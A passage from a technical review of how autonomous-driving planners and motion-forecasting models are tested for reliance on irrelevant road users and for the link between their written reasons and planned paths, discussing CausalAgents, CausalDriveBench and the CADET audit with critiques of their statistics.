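| None | 2.00 m | | |
| Noise, 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Bright | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Dark | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

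The error increases by 15% at most. Alpamayo R1 also receives the car's recent motion, which may keep its path roughly right when the images are poor. The images matter more at stop signals and when following another vehicle, where continuing as before is often wrong. The error increases most in these situations, by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m when following another vehicle.

The path moved by 4.1 m on average when the written reason stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 m when the reason changed. Each figure is the square root of the summed squared distances over all 64 points of the path, so dividing by 8 gives the typical distance per point, about 0.5 m and 2.7 m. The 5 m threshold corresponds to 0.6 m per point. A path that just exceeds it would normally stay within a lane's width of the clean plan, although Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe such a deviation as enough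 to leave several lanes at motorway speed.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between changes in reason and changes in path across the eight perturbation types, and one of 0.53 across 15,968 individual pairs of clean and perturbed runs. The 0.99 is much weaker evidence than the 0.53 because it rests on eight averages, six of which are just different strengths of pixel noise and fog. Stronger noise changes more reasons and moves more paths, so the averages would rise together even if the two were unrelated in any given scene. Suppose mild noise changed 20% of reasons and moved every path by 4 m, while heavy noise changed 50% and moved every path by 16 m. The averages would correlate perfectly, but at either noise level, knowing whether a reason changed would not help predict how far the path moved.

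The correlation of 0.53 is across individual runs, so it can show whether the paths that moved furthest were the ones whose reasons changed. Mixing mild and severe perturbations could account for part of it, but the correlation persists within each perturbation type, ranging from 0.38 to 0.64. The runs are not fully independent because each scene appears eight times. The correlation also relates changed reasons to how far the path moved, not to its error. Based on the published table, the share of changed reasons correlates at only about 0.80 with the increase in error across the eight types.

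Even a strong link in individual scenes wouldn't show that the reason caused the path. If noise hides the lead car, the model may write that the road is clear and also plan to keep its speed, with the same faulty image features producing each output separately. Those features would then be a confounder. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that the link is "correlational rather than causal". Random sampling of the model's output could also contribute. They reset the random seed before each run, but a slight change in the image can still lead to a different sentence and a different path. Running the clean images again with a second seed would show how often this happens without any noise.

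Another experiment limited the written output to a single token (a word or part of a word), which effectively removed the reason. The average error was 2.33 m without reasons and 2.06 m with them. Writing something therefore seems to improve the path, but this doesn't establish that the content of the reason guides it. The extra computation might help by itself, or the model might work badly when its output is cut short. A direct test would keep the image fixed and replace "the lead vehicle is braking" with "the road is clear". If the path didn't change, the stated reason would not be what made the car brake.

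## Testing whether models respond to the right road users

Deleting a road user from a recorded scene can show that a model relies on it, but judging whether that reliance is justified also requires knowing which road users the human driver was responding to. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label those road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Their benchmark, CausalAgents, tests motion forecasting models, which predict where a road user will go. The benchmark only uses predictions for the car that made the recording, so the task is close to that of a planner trained to imitate the car's driver.

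### How people labelled the causes

Five labellers watched each 20-second segment and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including by what it was likely to do. They were instructed to mark any road user they were unsure about. A road user counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it, and as non-causal otherwise.

Most of the causal road users received all five votes, but 24% received only one. This disagreement has little effect on the non-causal group, which excludes anyone who received a vote. The causal group is less reliable because some road users with a single vote may be irrelevant.

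On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users averaged 28 m from the car, compared with 49 m for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians, probably because many cars were parked and many pedestrians were off the road.

### What the deletions did

Roelofs and colleagues deleted four groups: all non-causal road users; a random selection of these, equal in number to the causal ones; all stationary road users, causal or not; and all causal road users. The random selection controls for the number of deletions.

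They tested three neural networks of different designs, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Each receives the recent tracks of all road users, a detailed map and the traffic signals, and outputs six possible paths. The error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six.

The average error can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose the error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 m in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m in another. The average is 0.35 m both times, although both predictions moved. The benchmark therefore averages the size of the change in each scene:

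$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|E_i^{\text{deleted}} - E_i^{\text{full}}\right|$$

where *E<sub>i</sub>* is the error in scene *i*. The last four columns give this measure for the versions trained to predict only the recording car.

| Model | Error, full scene | Non-causal deleted | Equal number of non-causal | Stationary deleted | Causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.141 m | 0.062 m | 0.094 m | 0.153 m |
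| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.067 m | 0.023 m | 0.043 m | 0.068 m |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.101 m | 0.042 m | 0.054 m | 0.122 m |

Deleting every non-causal road user raises MultiPath++'s average error by only 0.019 m, or 5%, but the mean absolute change per scene is 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. These figures imply that the scenes that got worse added 0.080 m to the average and the scenes that improved subtracted 0.061 m. The error fell in 43% of scenes. Most scenes changed by less than 0.1 m, but a few changed by more than a metre, some by as much as 8 m.

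Removing the non-causal road users changes SceneTransformer's error almost as much as removing the causal ones, but there are more than six times as many non-causal ones. When the numbers are equal, removing the causal ones has two and a half to three times the effect, so the models distinguish between the two groups to some extent. But the causal road users are also closer to the car, and a model that simply gave more weight to nearby road users could produce the same difference. A random control matched for distance would help separate the two explanations.

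If a researcher deletes the van that the driver braked for, a good model should predict a faster path. Its error against the recording should therefore rise, so the "causal deleted" column doesn't measure mistakes.

The measure can also miss real changes, since a predicted path that moves from 1 m left of the recorded one to 1 m right of it scores no change. Roelofs and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which divides the road into half-metre squares. Of the squares that the predicted paths crossed before or after the deletion, they calculated the fraction crossed both times. The random control also had the smallest effect on this measure. The second measure ignores the speed and probability of each path, so predicted braking registers only as a shorter line.

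### The missing right turn

In one scene, the recording car turned right, and SceneTransformer's predictions for the full scene included that turn. After the researchers deleted all the non-causal road users, none of the model's predicted paths turned right.

In other scenes, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road once the irrelevant traffic was deleted, and an overfitted version of it slowed down for no reason when the road became emptier. Deletion sometimes improved predictions. In one scene, SceneTransformer failed to predict that the car would drive straight on, possibly because of an irrelevant vehicle in front, but predicted this correctly after the deletion.

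Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer where the road goes from other road users instead of the map. A row of parked cars, for example, usually marks the edge of a road, but it would be a spurious cue for a model that already has the map. Alternatively, the model may use up its six paths on different speeds for the same manoeuvre, and a deletion may change which manoeuvres it covers.

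The missing turn is less worrying for a planner, which usually receives a navigation command. A forecasting model isn't told the car's destination, so the surrounding traffic may be useful evidence of whether the car will turn. Irrelevant traffic could still make a planner misjudge its speed or lane position. A planner also has to follow one path, so it can fail when a deletion changes which path ranks first, even if a good path remains among the other five.

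Forecasting errors also affect planners that rely on predictions of other vehicles. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) describe two cars that move alike until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A model that relies on the similarity may predict that both will continue straight, and a planner that acts on this prediction may drive into the turning car.

### Are the labels right, and is the emptied scene fair?

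The labels record what people watching a video believed about a driver. Nobody could repeat the drive without the parked car to see whether the driver would have done the same. The labellers were also told not to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they would mark only the one directly ahead.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that CausalAgents overlooks indirect causes. If cars at the front of a queue are braking, the car directly ahead of the autonomous vehicle will soon brake too. Deleting the front cars removes that warning, so a model that then predicts a faster path for the vehicle has responded correctly, but CausalAgents would count the change as a failure.

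Their second objection is that the labellers judged road users individually, but the benchmark deletes them together. Suppose two pedestrians block a lane. Removing one leaves the lane blocked, but removing both clears it. CausalAgents' labellers would probably have marked both pedestrians, since either would influence a driver, so this example is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems. But in Rahimi and colleagues' simulations, the tracked person often changed course when more than two individually non-causal neighbours were removed.

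The researchers used a simulator because it can replay a scene without a given person, which shows that person's true effect. On average, six forecasting models misjudged the effect of non-causal neighbours by 0.02 to 0.05, of direct causes by 0.33 to 0.72, and of indirect causes by 0.35 to 0.72. They conclude that models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating the relevant ones, especially indirect causes.

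This doesn't refute CausalAgents. The simulation deleted one neighbour at a time, and CausalAgents also found much smaller effects when it deleted fewer road users. The simulated people were walking in an open area, where inferring the shape of a road from neighbours would help a model little. Errors for causal neighbours can also be larger because their true effects are larger.

Deleting an average of 87% of the road users also creates scenes that may be rare in the training data. Roelofs and colleagues accept that this unfamiliarity could explain part of the result, since the effect grew with the share of road users deleted.

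### Training with deletions

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on scenes with some road users removed should help. Roelofs and colleagues tried this by removing each road user with a probability of 10% during training.

In the version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users, dropping stationary ones lowered the original error from 0.900 to 0.819 m. The mean change under non-causal deletion fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m, or from 25.1% to 22.3% of the original error. In a second experiment, the researchers used the human labels to drop only non-causal road users. The change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 m, but the original error fell almost in proportion, so the relative change fell only from 38% to 37%.

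The weak result doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as an explanation. A scene missing a tenth of its irrelevant road users is still very different from one missing all of them, so the training barely covered the scenes used in the test.

More training data also helped, reducing MultiPath++'s relative change from 37.0% with a tenth of the data to 25.1% with all of it. Irrelevant traffic varies from scene to scene, so a model that sees more examples is less likely to learn an accidental link, such as one between a distant parked car and a right turn. More recordings of the same kind do little to correct reliance on a cue as stable as current speed.

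### Are later models less sensitive?

Ahmadi and colleagues repeated the non-causal deletions on a later model, MTR, and on their own model, CRiTIC. CRiTIC estimates which road users influence one another and suppresses information from the rest. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) tested MTR and another model, EDA. The table gives the mean change per scene as a percentage of the original error.

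| Model | Tested by | Non-causal deleted | Causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Roelofs and colleagues | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 25.7% | 31.1% |
| MTR | Ahmadi and colleagues | 21.5% | |
| CRiTIC | Ahmadi and colleagues | 9.9% | |
| MTR | Jost and colleagues | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | Jost and colleagues | 17.0% | 72.7% |

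The later models appear less sensitive to irrelevant road users and more responsive to relevant ones. But MTR's result was 12.7% in one study and 21.5% in the other, so differences in training and testing may account for much of the trend. In Ahmadi and colleagues' test, MTR's error changed by 0.073 metres, slightly more than SceneTransformer's 0.067 in 2022, but the percentage was smaller because MTR's original error was larger.

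CRiTIC's sensitivity is low, but its original error is higher than MTR's, at 0.389 m compared with 0.339 m. A less restrictive setting lowers the error to 0.362 m but raises the sensitivity to 16.0%. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model that ignored all other road users would have perfect robustness by this measure.

Jost and colleagues also measured how much each road user helps or harms a prediction. They used Shapley values, which average the change in error from adding one road user over many combinations of the others. For QEANet, a model trained on nuScenes, the error was 1.05 m with all road users, 1.12 m with none, and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones. Part of the improvement to 0.96 m comes from hindsight, because identifying the helpful road users requires the recorded future path. The researchers call the harmful road users "confounding agents", although they need not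 be confounders in the causal sense.

Five QEANet networks trained with different random seeds differed almost as much as chance would predict in which road users were helpful to them. A deletion test on one trained network may therefore reveal little about which road users another network of the same design relies on, even if the two have similar average errors. In MTR, the road users that people had labelled causal were only slightly more likely to help than the others.

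### Active, dormant and distractor road users

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the elements of a driving scene into three categories: active, dormant and distractor. When a car proceeds at a green light, the light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. A pedestrian about to reach the crossing is dormant because they aren't affecting the car yet but might step into the road. A parked car at the roadside is a distractor. A division into causal and non-causal would have no separate category for the pedestrian.

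They record these relations in a causal scene graph, where arrows run from road users, signals and obstacles to the ego vehicle. Other arrows connect the objects to one another, for example when a traffic light controls the car ahead. Formally, an object *X* is active if

$$S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

where *G* is the scene, *G*<sup>−X</sup> is the same scene with *X* absent for the previous two seconds, and *S* is the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and change of heading. *X* is dormant if it isn't active but one realistic action within half a second could make it so. Anything else is a distractor.

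The definition excludes sudden events such as a parked car's door opening, so that car counts as a distractor, though a careful driver might still leave room for the door. CausalAgents' labellers had to consider what a road user was likely to do, so they might have marked some of the dormant objects as causal.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drew the graphs for scenes from nuScenes, and people checked all of them. They corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid graphs, mostly by changing an object's category, often from cause to distractor. The finished benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as what is constraining the car now, which single change would make a dormant object matter, and whether removing a distractor would change anything. A later check of 365 randomly selected questions found errors in 0.82%.

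For 1,000 of the questions, the benchmark also provides a counterfactual trajectory, the path the car should take if the scene were different. A language model proposed these paths with the help of programs that checked for collisions, lane position and feasible motion, so they are plausible answers rather than recordings of real driving.

Chembu and colleagues tested three general vision-language models and ten vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output words and a path. The table shows six of the thirteen. The last two columns give the average distance of the model's path from the recorded path and from the counterfactual one, for questions about what the car should do after a change.

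| Model | All questions | Active | Dormant | Distractor | Error, recorded | Error, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Orion | 57.3% | 30.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 65.9% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
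| WiseAD | 39.4% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 34.5% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 30.7% | 32.7% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |

Four models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. The benchmark also counts an answer as wrong if the program can't read it, so these low scores don't necessarily mean the models misunderstand causes.

On average, the driving models did 6.8 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the general models did 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues take this as a sign that training for driving leads models to treat conspicuous objects as causes. A tendency to answer "yes" could also produce a similar gap, since the right answer to many distractor questions is "no". Orion did much better on distractors than on active objects, which may be because it tends to answer "no".

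UniDrive-VLA had the lowest error on recorded paths but came seventh on the questions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.1. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

The counterfactual errors show that some models barely changed their path, some swerved wildly and others stopped. However, the scene was changed only in the wording of the question. If the question describes a hypothetical red light while the cameras show a green one, a model that keeps to its original path may be relying on its camera images. That is a failure to reason about a hypothetical scene, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore a real red light.

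Chembu and colleagues also replaced several models' written reasons with contradictory ones. Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't change, which suggests that it did not depend on the written reason. But they tried this on only one scene, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

### Removing the object from the images

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids the conflict between text and images by editing the images. It removes the object the model named as its reason, keeps the car's motion history, and runs the model again to get a new reason and a new path. It then compares how much the path moves with how much it moves when the cameras are blanked.

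This comparison puts models with different visual sensitivity on a common scale, but it can give a copycat planner too good a score, as can the share of a response that remains in fog. Suppose removing the lead car moves a sound planner's path by 3 m and blanking the cameras moves it by 10 m, a ratio of 0.3. If the same changes move a copycat planner's path by 0.2 m and 0.4 m, its ratio is 0.5, although it hardly uses its cameras.

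The test also removes only objects that the model mentions, so it would miss a parked car that affects the path but never appears in the stated reason. Finding such a car requires an independent judgement of which objects are relevant, either from people, as in CausalAgents, or from physical calculations, as in *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners*.

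## Perturbing a planner's internal object representations

To remove a parked car from camera footage, a researcher has to repaint the road behind it in every image that shows the car. Many planners condense the images into queries, vectors that each represent one detected object or map element. With these planners, a researcher can instead delete or distort a query, which takes less work because the images don't need editing.

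### What a query contains

A query starts as a generic slot with initial values learned in training. As the network processes a frame, the query collects information about one thing in the scene, such as a van's position, size and speed. VAD has object queries for detection, map queries for lanes and road edges, agent queries for the motion of other road users, and an ego query for the car itself. For planning, the ego query gathers information from the agent and map queries through attention, which computes a weighted average of their contents.

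Changing a query takes little compute because the heavy computation happens earlier. CADET, the physics-grounded audit by Guo and colleagues, runs the image-processing and detection stages once per frame and stores the result, then deletes one object at a time and reruns only the planning module. This let the researchers test 4,016 detected objects in 81 nuScenes frames within minutes, on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Editing the images instead would have required producing 4,016 altered scenes with six camera views each and running the whole network on every one.

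The test makes this saving by skipping perception, so it can miss effects that arise there. If parked cars helped the network locate the edge of the road, their influence is already in the map queries and remains after the cars' own queries are deleted. Detectors can also produce two queries for the same car, in which case deleting one changes little and the car appears to matter less than it does.

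CADET replaces queries in SparseDrive with zeros, but a zeroed query can still take some of the attention weight, unlike one that is removed. Attention gives each query a score and a weight proportional to *e* raised to that score. If a van scores 2 and a parked car scores 1, the van gets 73% of the weight and the car 27%. Removing the car would give the van 100%. But a vector of zeros typically scores 0, so replacing the car with zeros would leave 12% of the weight on the empty slot. Some of the resulting change in the plan may therefore come from that slot.

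### Noise on road users and lanes

An early use of internal noise was in training, to make the planner more robust. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) injected noise at the input of each of UniAD's five modules, which handle tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning. An algorithm searched for the noise that most increased the modules' combined loss, and the planner trained on the result. Because the noise enters every module together, this method can't show which information a plan depends on.

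Tang and colleagues tested VAD-tiny and CausalVAD by adding uniform noise to either the queries for road users or those for the map. The table gives the L2 error and collision rate on nuScenes. The supplement doesn't specify what the noise factor multiplies.

| Noise | VAD-tiny, road users | CausalVAD, road users | VAD-tiny, map | CausalVAD, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m, 0.44% | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.74 m, 0.44% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
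| × 0.5 | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.55 m, 0.14% | 0.79 m, 0.44% | 0.55 m, 0.10% |
| × 0.7 | 0.84 m, 1.77% | 0.57 m, 0.20% | 1.08 m, 0.49% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| × 0.9 | 0.98 m, 1.87% | 0.63 m, 0.38% | 2.35 m, 2.37% | 0.86 m, 0.49% |

CausalVAD's L2 error rises less than VAD-tiny's in every row, both in metres and proportionally. Under the strongest map noise, VAD-tiny's error more than triples, while CausalVAD's rises by 59%. The triangle inequality implies that this noise moved VAD-tiny's path by at least 1.61 m on average and CausalVAD's by at most 1.40 m, so CausalVAD responded less. In the other five comparisons, the possible ranges of path movement overlap, so the errors don't establish which planner responded less.

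The two scores are also sensitive to different information. At × 0.7 strength, noise on road users quadruples VAD-tiny's collision rate but raises its L2 error by only 14%. Map noise of the same strength raises the L2 error by 46% and barely affects collisions. In most frames the shape of the road probably determines the path, while other road users matter in the few frames where a collision is possible.

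Tang and colleagues conclude that the test "quantitatively proves" that CausalVAD has cut spurious links inside the network. They intended the noise to strengthen those links, including a path from the map queries back to the BEV grid and then through the object queries to the plan. But in their causal graph, information flows from the BEV grid to the map queries, not back. Noise in the map queries can reach the plan only directly or through the predicted motion of other road users. Both routes are legitimate, because lanes limit where everyone can drive.

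A planner that withstands this noise may use the map less. Curb collision results could have helped check this, but the supplement doesn't include them. Noise on road users is ambiguous in the same way, since it corrupts both the parked cars and the van that is cutting in.

The test also suits CausalVAD because its added modules filter exactly these two kinds of query before planning. Doing well on it doesn't show that the planner would resist a misleading cue that enters by another route, such as the BEV grid, or that the filter works by removing confounders, as claimed. One control would be to keep the filter but replace its stored driving contexts with random vectors. If that version were just as stable, removing confounders couldn't be the explanation.

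Comparing two networks in this way is also difficult because the numbers in a query have no physical unit, whereas a speed error of 10 km/h is the same for every planner. If the entries in CausalVAD's queries are twice as large as those in VAD-tiny's, noise of a fixed size disturbs them half as much in proportion.

One remedy is to scale the noise to the variation in each network's internal vectors. Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024) do something similar while training *CaDeT*, a model that predicts the motion of road users. They estimate how much the mean and spread of the vectors vary within a batch of training samples, and draw perturbations from that range. They perturb the vectors because altering connections in the scene directly could make it unrealistic.

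Tang and colleagues cite CaDeT as a precedent for their noise test, but CaDeT's robustness tests were different. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues altered the observed tracks of road users and deleted road users labelled irrelevant in CausalAgents. The deletions changed CaDeT's error by an average of 10% per scene, compared with 21% for MTR.

### How CADET scores an object

CADET (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named CaDeT, examines a trained planner without retraining it and looks for objects that the planner uses but shouldn't. This requires estimating how much each object influences the plan and whether the object could physically matter.

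To measure influence, CADET deletes the object's query and records how far the planned path moves, *r<sub>i</sub>*. It then divides by the largest value in the frame:

$$\tilde I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

The most influential object in any frame therefore has an influence of 1, however small its effect is in metres.

Physical relevance comes from the planner's own detections:

$$\rho_i = c_i \times \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \times \omega_{\kappa_i}$$

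Here *c* is the detector's confidence that the object exists, π is high for objects in or near the car's path, τ is high for objects on course to meet the car soon, and ω is a weight for the type of object. Because the formula takes a maximum, a van in the next lane can count as relevant before it reaches the car's own lane. The formula doesn't depend on how often objects and actions occurred together in the training data, so a spurious cue can't raise an object's relevance even if it holds in every recording, which is the case where invariance methods fail.

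CADET combines the two in a score that is high when a physically irrelevant object has a large influence:

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments such as sun, rain and night. σ measures that variation and λ sets its weight. CADET flags an object if its score exceeds 0.5, but a protective gate exempts objects with a relevance of at least 0.6.

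Take a mailbox beside the road, with invented values. The detector is 90% confident, the mailbox is well outside the car's path (π = 0.1), it isn't on a collision course (τ = 0), and its type has a weight of 0.5. Its relevance is

$$\rho = 0.9 \times \max(0.1,\,0) \times 0.5 = 0.045$$

Deleting the mailbox moves the path by 1.2 m. Deleting a van that is cutting in moves it by 1.5 m, the most of any object in the frame, so the mailbox has an influence of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. If this influence doesn't vary between environments, the mailbox's score is 0.8 × 0.955 = 0.76, and CADET flags it. The van has an influence of 1, but if its relevance is, say, 0.8, its score is only 0.2.

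In this example the van is safe even without the gate. An object with a relevance of 0.6 can't score above 0.4 unless the last factor raises it, so the gate matters only when CADET has data from several environments. Guo and colleagues report that moving the gate anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 left their results essentially unchanged, which follows largely from this arithmetic.

More worryingly, if each factor in the formula is at most 1, an object's relevance can't exceed the detector's confidence. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane in fog and the detector is only 40% confident. The pedestrian's relevance is then at most 0.4. If the planner rightly brakes for the pedestrian, and the pedestrian has the largest influence in the frame, the score is at least 0.6 and CADET would flag the pedestrian as a spurious cue. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that relevance scores are wrong when the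 detector misjudges position or speed, but low confidence alone can cause this error.

Relevance also covers only the next few seconds, so an object behind the car or off to one side scores near zero if it can't affect the car in that time. A careful driver may still slow down for a child standing at the kerb, even though *CausalDriveBench* would classify the child as dormant. CADET could wrongly count that caution as causal confusion.

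### Three tests and a loophole

CADET flags individual objects, but comparing planners requires scores for a whole planner. Guo and colleagues define three:

| Score | Change to the scene | What a sound planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | Irrelevant objects disappear | Keeps its plan |
| Response index | Something relevant changes | Adjusts its plan |
| Consistency score | Only the style changes | Keeps its plan |

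The response index is necessary because a planner that ignored everything would have perfect stability. The consistency score requires style changes that don't affect how the car should drive. Rain, for example, changes how a road looks but also lengthens the braking distance, so a planner that slows down in rain hasn't failed.

CADET can also intervene while the planner runs, by deleting the flagged objects and planning again. Guo and colleagues call this test-time causal masking. Masking can inflate the stability index, which measures how far the plan moves when the irrelevant objects are deleted, because deleting objects that are already masked can't change the plan. A method that masked every irrelevant object would score a perfect 1, whatever the planner had learned.

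An insertion test closes the loophole by adding an object instead of removing one. The researcher puts a new mailbox well away from the road, runs the planner and its masking procedure from the beginning, and measures how far the plan moves. Earlier deletions no longer help, because the procedure has to recognise and neutralise the new mailbox. The researcher also has to establish that the object is irrelevant without relying on CADET's relevance score, or the test would share the masking procedure's mistakes.

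### The mailbox and the billboard

Nobody knows for certain which cues a real planner has wrongly learned. Guo and colleagues therefore built SpurGen, a synthetic benchmark of 400 scenes, and wrote a simple planner with two deliberate faults. It brakes for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards only in sunny scenes. Otherwise it brakes for real hazards, with extra caution for pedestrians at night and for vehicles cutting in during rain.

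| Object | Number | Average relevance | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 402 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian | 153 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Tree | 851 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Billboard | 171 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The benchmark's 255 cases of spurious reliance are probably all 204 mailboxes and the 51 billboards in sunny scenes. If billboards have no influence in other weather, their average influence of 0.25 works out to about 0.84 in sunny scenes, the same as for mailboxes.

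The next table compares ways of choosing which objects to flag. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are spurious cues, recall is the share of spurious cues that the method flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The last three columns show the effect of masking the flagged objects.

| Objects flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Stability | Response | Share masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
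| None | | | | 0.46 | 0.69 | |
| Random | | | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 13% |
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Low relevance | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Influence varies with environment | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 27% |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13% |

Flagging by influence alone catches nearly all the spurious cues, but about two thirds of the objects it flags are not spurious, mostly vehicles and pedestrians that the planner correctly brakes for. Masking them lowers the response index from 0.69 to 0.17. The test for variation between environments misses the mailbox, whose influence is the same everywhere, and flags pedestrians because the planner responds to them differently at night. CADET avoids both errors, and its F1 score stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added noise to positions, speeds and confidence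 values.

This experiment shows clearly why influence and relevance have to be combined, but it is an easy test of the relevance score. The synthetic planner brakes for vehicles that are in its path or about to collide with it, and CADET calculates relevance from much the same quantities, so the score nearly has the answers built in. In real traffic, relevance also depends on cues such as eye contact or a turn signal, which the formula leaves out.

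In Guo and colleagues' own results, masking every object of low relevance gives perfect stability and an equally good response to real hazards on all four versions of the synthetic planner they tried. This contradicts another of their claims, that CADET is the only method that raises stability without reducing the planner's response to real hazards. They object that masking removes 67% of the objects, which is a reasonable concern for a real car, where relevance scores will sometimes be wrong. In SpurGen it does no harm, because most of those objects are trees that the planner ignores anyway.

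Random masking raises the stability index from 0.46 to 0.66, about 40% of CADET's improvement. A method can therefore raise the index without identifying which objects are spurious. The consistency score stayed above 0.99 throughout, so it doesn't distinguish the methods.

SpurGen examines each scene once, so it can't test the part of the score that compares environments. To test that part, Guo and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial objects with chosen values of influence, relevance and variation. Some had moderate relevance but an influence that varied between environments. Influence and relevance together caught 19% of these objects, and adding the variation term raised the share to 77%. The researchers had given these objects the property that the term measures, so the result confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't show that real spurious cues have that property.

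### The SparseDrive audit

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to the public version of SparseDrive, using 81 frames from a small subset of nuScenes. They measured influence as the change in the planned path relative to the path itself.

| Objects | Average influence |
|---|---|
| Relevant (relevance of at least 0.6) | 0.046 |
| Irrelevant (relevance below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

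For a car driving straight at 10 m/s, an influence of 0.046 would shift a typical point on the path by about 0.9 m, and an influence of 0.005 would shift it by about 0.1 m. Relevant objects have about 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive mostly relies on the right objects.

The ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the planner's ability to identify causes. If the other factors can't exceed 1, an object needs a detection confidence of at least 0.6 to enter the relevant group. The irrelevant group can include detections with a confidence as low as 0.25. Relevant objects also tend to be closer, so part of the difference may reflect distance, as with CausalAgents. Comparing objects matched for distance and confidence would show how much of the difference remains.

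Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant object in a frame moves the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046). They call this reliance real and occasionally severe. But they are comparing the largest of about 39 irrelevant influences with an average relevant one, and the largest of 39 values would be far above their mean even if nothing unusual were happening. For example, if the irrelevant influences followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the largest of 39 would average about 0.021.

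The observed 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant objects seem to stand out. How serious this is depends on how 0.048 compares with the largest influence among the relevant objects. If a frame had five relevant objects and their influences followed the same kind of distribution with a mean of 0.046, the largest would average about 0.105.

A similar problem affects the flagged objects. Their average influence was 0.056, compared with 0.047 for the relevant ones, and Guo and colleagues describe this difference as a direct sign of causal confusion. However, CADET selects objects partly for their high influence. Single frames provide no variation between environments to measure, so an object can be flagged only if its influence is more than half of the largest in the frame. The relevant objects did not have to meet this threshold.

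Suppose a frame has three relevant objects with influences of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and one irrelevant object with an influence of 0.056. CADET flags the irrelevant object, whose influence exceeds the relevant objects' average of 0.047, even though the planner responds most strongly to a relevant object.

Dividing by the largest influence in the frame also makes the number of flags hard to interpret. If no object in a frame moves the plan by more than a centimetre, the most influential one still scores 1, and CADET will flag it if its relevance is below 0.5. CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame, and influence alone flagged 2.26. In single frames, every object that CADET flags should also exceed the influence threshold, so CADET judged about 72% of the influential objects to be spurious. That share is high for a planner that mostly relies on the right objects. Frames in which no object had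 much influence, or relevant objects that the detector was unsure about, could explain it.

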